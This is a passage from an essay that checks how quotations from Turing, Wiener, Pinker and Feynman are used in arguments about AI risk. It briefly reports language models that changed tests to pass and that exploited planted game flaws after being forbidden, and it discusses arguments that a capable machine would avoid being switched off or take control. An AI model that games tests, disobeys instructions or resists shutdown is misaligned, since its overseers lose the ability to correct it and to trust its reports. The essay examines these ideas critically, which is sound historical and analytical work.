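2. With one light on the answer must be yes, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*.
3. With both on, the total *a* + *b* is therefore more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, and the neuron wrongly answers yes.

No choice of weights avoids this problem, but adding another layer of neurons does. Researchers later found good ways to train networks with many layers, and machines now recognise faces and translate speech. Cornell University, where Rosenblatt had worked, claimed in 2019 that he had been sixty years too soon.

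Rosenblatt based his expectations on the idea that a machine could learn from examples by changing its own connections. That idea lasted, though it needed more layers, data and computing power than he had. Its success doesn't support the claim about consciousness, because a network can learn to translate speech whether or not it is conscious.

### Turing on machines taking control

Turing made his best-known remark about the danger of intelligent machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave around 1951 to the '51 Society, a discussion group in Manchester. He said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he asks how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

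Turing's talk is playful. He asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible. He expected opposition from intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs, and assured them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He compared the prospect of machines taking control to Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a nation destroys its machines for fear that they will evolve into its masters.

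Turing was at least partly serious about the danger of machines overtaking us. In a BBC talk in May 1951, he called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could reasonably make people anxious. If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He compared it with the possibility of pigs or rats overtaking us, which he thought was much further off. He also imagined people keeping the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he thought we would still feel humbled.

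Anyone who quotes Turing can fairly say that he took seriously the possibility that machines would outstrip people, but not that he thought it was close. He expected it to happen soon after machines began to think, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Both reasons still hold, because engineers can store and copy a language model indefinitely, and several copies can exchange text much faster than people talk.

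These reasons concern ability, though, and Turing didn't explain why a more capable machine would take control. Writers who use his remark today have to supply that explanation. Some argue that a machine can reach almost any goal more easily if nobody can switch it off. Others use Wiener's argument that people may give a machine the wrong goal.

### Two readings of Wiener

In 2019 the literary agent John Brockman published *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays that took Wiener's book *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its starting point. Russell called his contribution "The Purpose Put into the Machine", after Wiener's 1960 advice that people should make sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. The psychologist Steven Pinker also drew on Wiener but reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

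In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker discusses Wiener's account of feedback. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with its setting and corrects the difference. Wiener thought that laws, customs and the press could do something similar for a society by letting its members report problems and fix them. Pinker argues that this defence of an open society conflicts with Wiener's fear of technology, because a society that can correct itself can also control its machines.

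Pinker quotes the Wiener passages favored by worried readers, but only to reject them. In one, Wiener compares a learning machine to a genie that need not make the decisions its owner would have made. In another, he warns of a new fascism that depends on machines to govern. Pinker replies that repression has depended on institutions far more than on technology, since governments jailed and executed people for their opinions in the age of the quill pen.

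That is a good answer to the fear of fascism, but a weaker one to the djinnee. A society corrects its mistakes after people notice them, and Wiener argued that a fast machine may do irreversible harm before then. Pinker calls stories about literal-minded machines self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that is brilliant yet misunderstands its instructions. But Wiener's example of a bottle factory that ruins its owner by making too many bottles does not depend on genius. A machine can also disobey an instruction it understands, since some language models still used planted flaws in games after Roth and colleagues had forbidden it.

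Pinker's essay also contains remarks that are now dated. He wrote that AI systems worked only where "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary". By 2025 language models were solving mathematical Olympiad problems that require all three. His argument that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want to dominate is unaffected, because it didn't depend on how capable the machines were.

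In a note introducing the essay, Brockman quotes Wiener's statement that the danger comes not from the machine itself but from "what man makes of it". In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener says in the same sentence that he is underlining Butler's warning in *Erewhon*. He feared that a small group would use machines to control everyone else. Without this context, the statement sounds reassuring.

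Freethink instead presents Wiener as an early alarmist whose prophecies "didn't come true". That is fair for the mass unemployment he predicted in 1949, but many of his warnings were conditional. He wrote that people could be humble and live well with the help of machines, or be arrogant and die. Such a warning doesn't specify when the harm would occur, and people may have escaped it partly because they took precautions.

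### Feynman and language models

Open Culture applied Feynman's remark to present AI in general. Many readers in 2025 would have thought of language models, which write fluently but also invent facts. Feynman was talking about EURISKO, a program in which one rule had earned a top rating by giving itself credit for other rules' discoveries. The comparison fits some faults of present AI better than others.

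The comparison with EURISKO works best for shortcuts. When a language model changes the tests instead of repairing the program it was asked to fix, it raises its score without doing the work, as EURISKO's rule did. But the rule interfered with its own rating while EURISKO was running, whereas a language model usually learns the shortcut in training and repeats it later.

Feynman's story and the facts that models invent are alike mostly in the words used to describe them. Nothing in the story resembles a model that gives a false birthday when it lacks the correct one, though tests that reward guessing are at least distantly similar to EURISKO's faulty ratings. Errors in probability that disappear when a model works through the calculation have nothing to do with scores.

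Feynman's remark is therefore a good description of reward hacking and a poor one of language models' faults in general.

### Four checks

These cases suggest four checks for anyone who comes across an old quotation in an argument about AI:

1. **Find out whether the person said it.** Look for the earliest printed source and for any denial. Minsky's forecast in *Life* doesn't pass, and the perceptron report passes only for the claims that the reporter credits to Rosenblatt.
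2. **Read the surrounding passage.** Wiener's line about "what man makes of it" turns from a reassurance into a warning within a single sentence.
3. **Ask what the speaker could have known.** By 1960 Wiener knew of a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, so he had a small example of what worried him. Turing had nothing comparable in 1951. Feynman knew EURISKO through a story and got several details wrong.
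4. **Ask whether the reason still applies.** Pinker's argument about motives doesn't depend on the technology of 2019, but his description of what AI systems could do was out of date within a few years.

The fourth check determines how strongly a quotation counts as evidence about present AI. If a tape turned up of Minsky giving Darrach exactly the forecast in the article, it would show that he had badly misjudged the programs of 1970, which followed rules that people had written. It would be almost no evidence of how fast neural networks will improve. But even if Wiener's 1960 paper turned out to be a forgery, it would still be dangerous to run a machine that can do permanent harm before anyone notices, because the argument doesn't depend on who made it.

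People who quote failed forecasts to show that experts are often overconfident need to quote them accurately and in context, because their evidence is what the experts said. But they too need to know why the forecasts failed before they can apply the lesson to anyone today. The optimists of 1957 assumed that methods that worked on small problems would work on large ones. Forecasters who assume this now deserve the same doubt, but those who rely on measurements of large systems may be wrong for some other reason.

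Anyone reading Turing and Wiener in 2026 can look at some seventy years of evidence that neither of them had. It can make sense to trust an expert without knowing her reasons because she has usually seen evidence that her listeners haven't, but that justification doesn't apply here.
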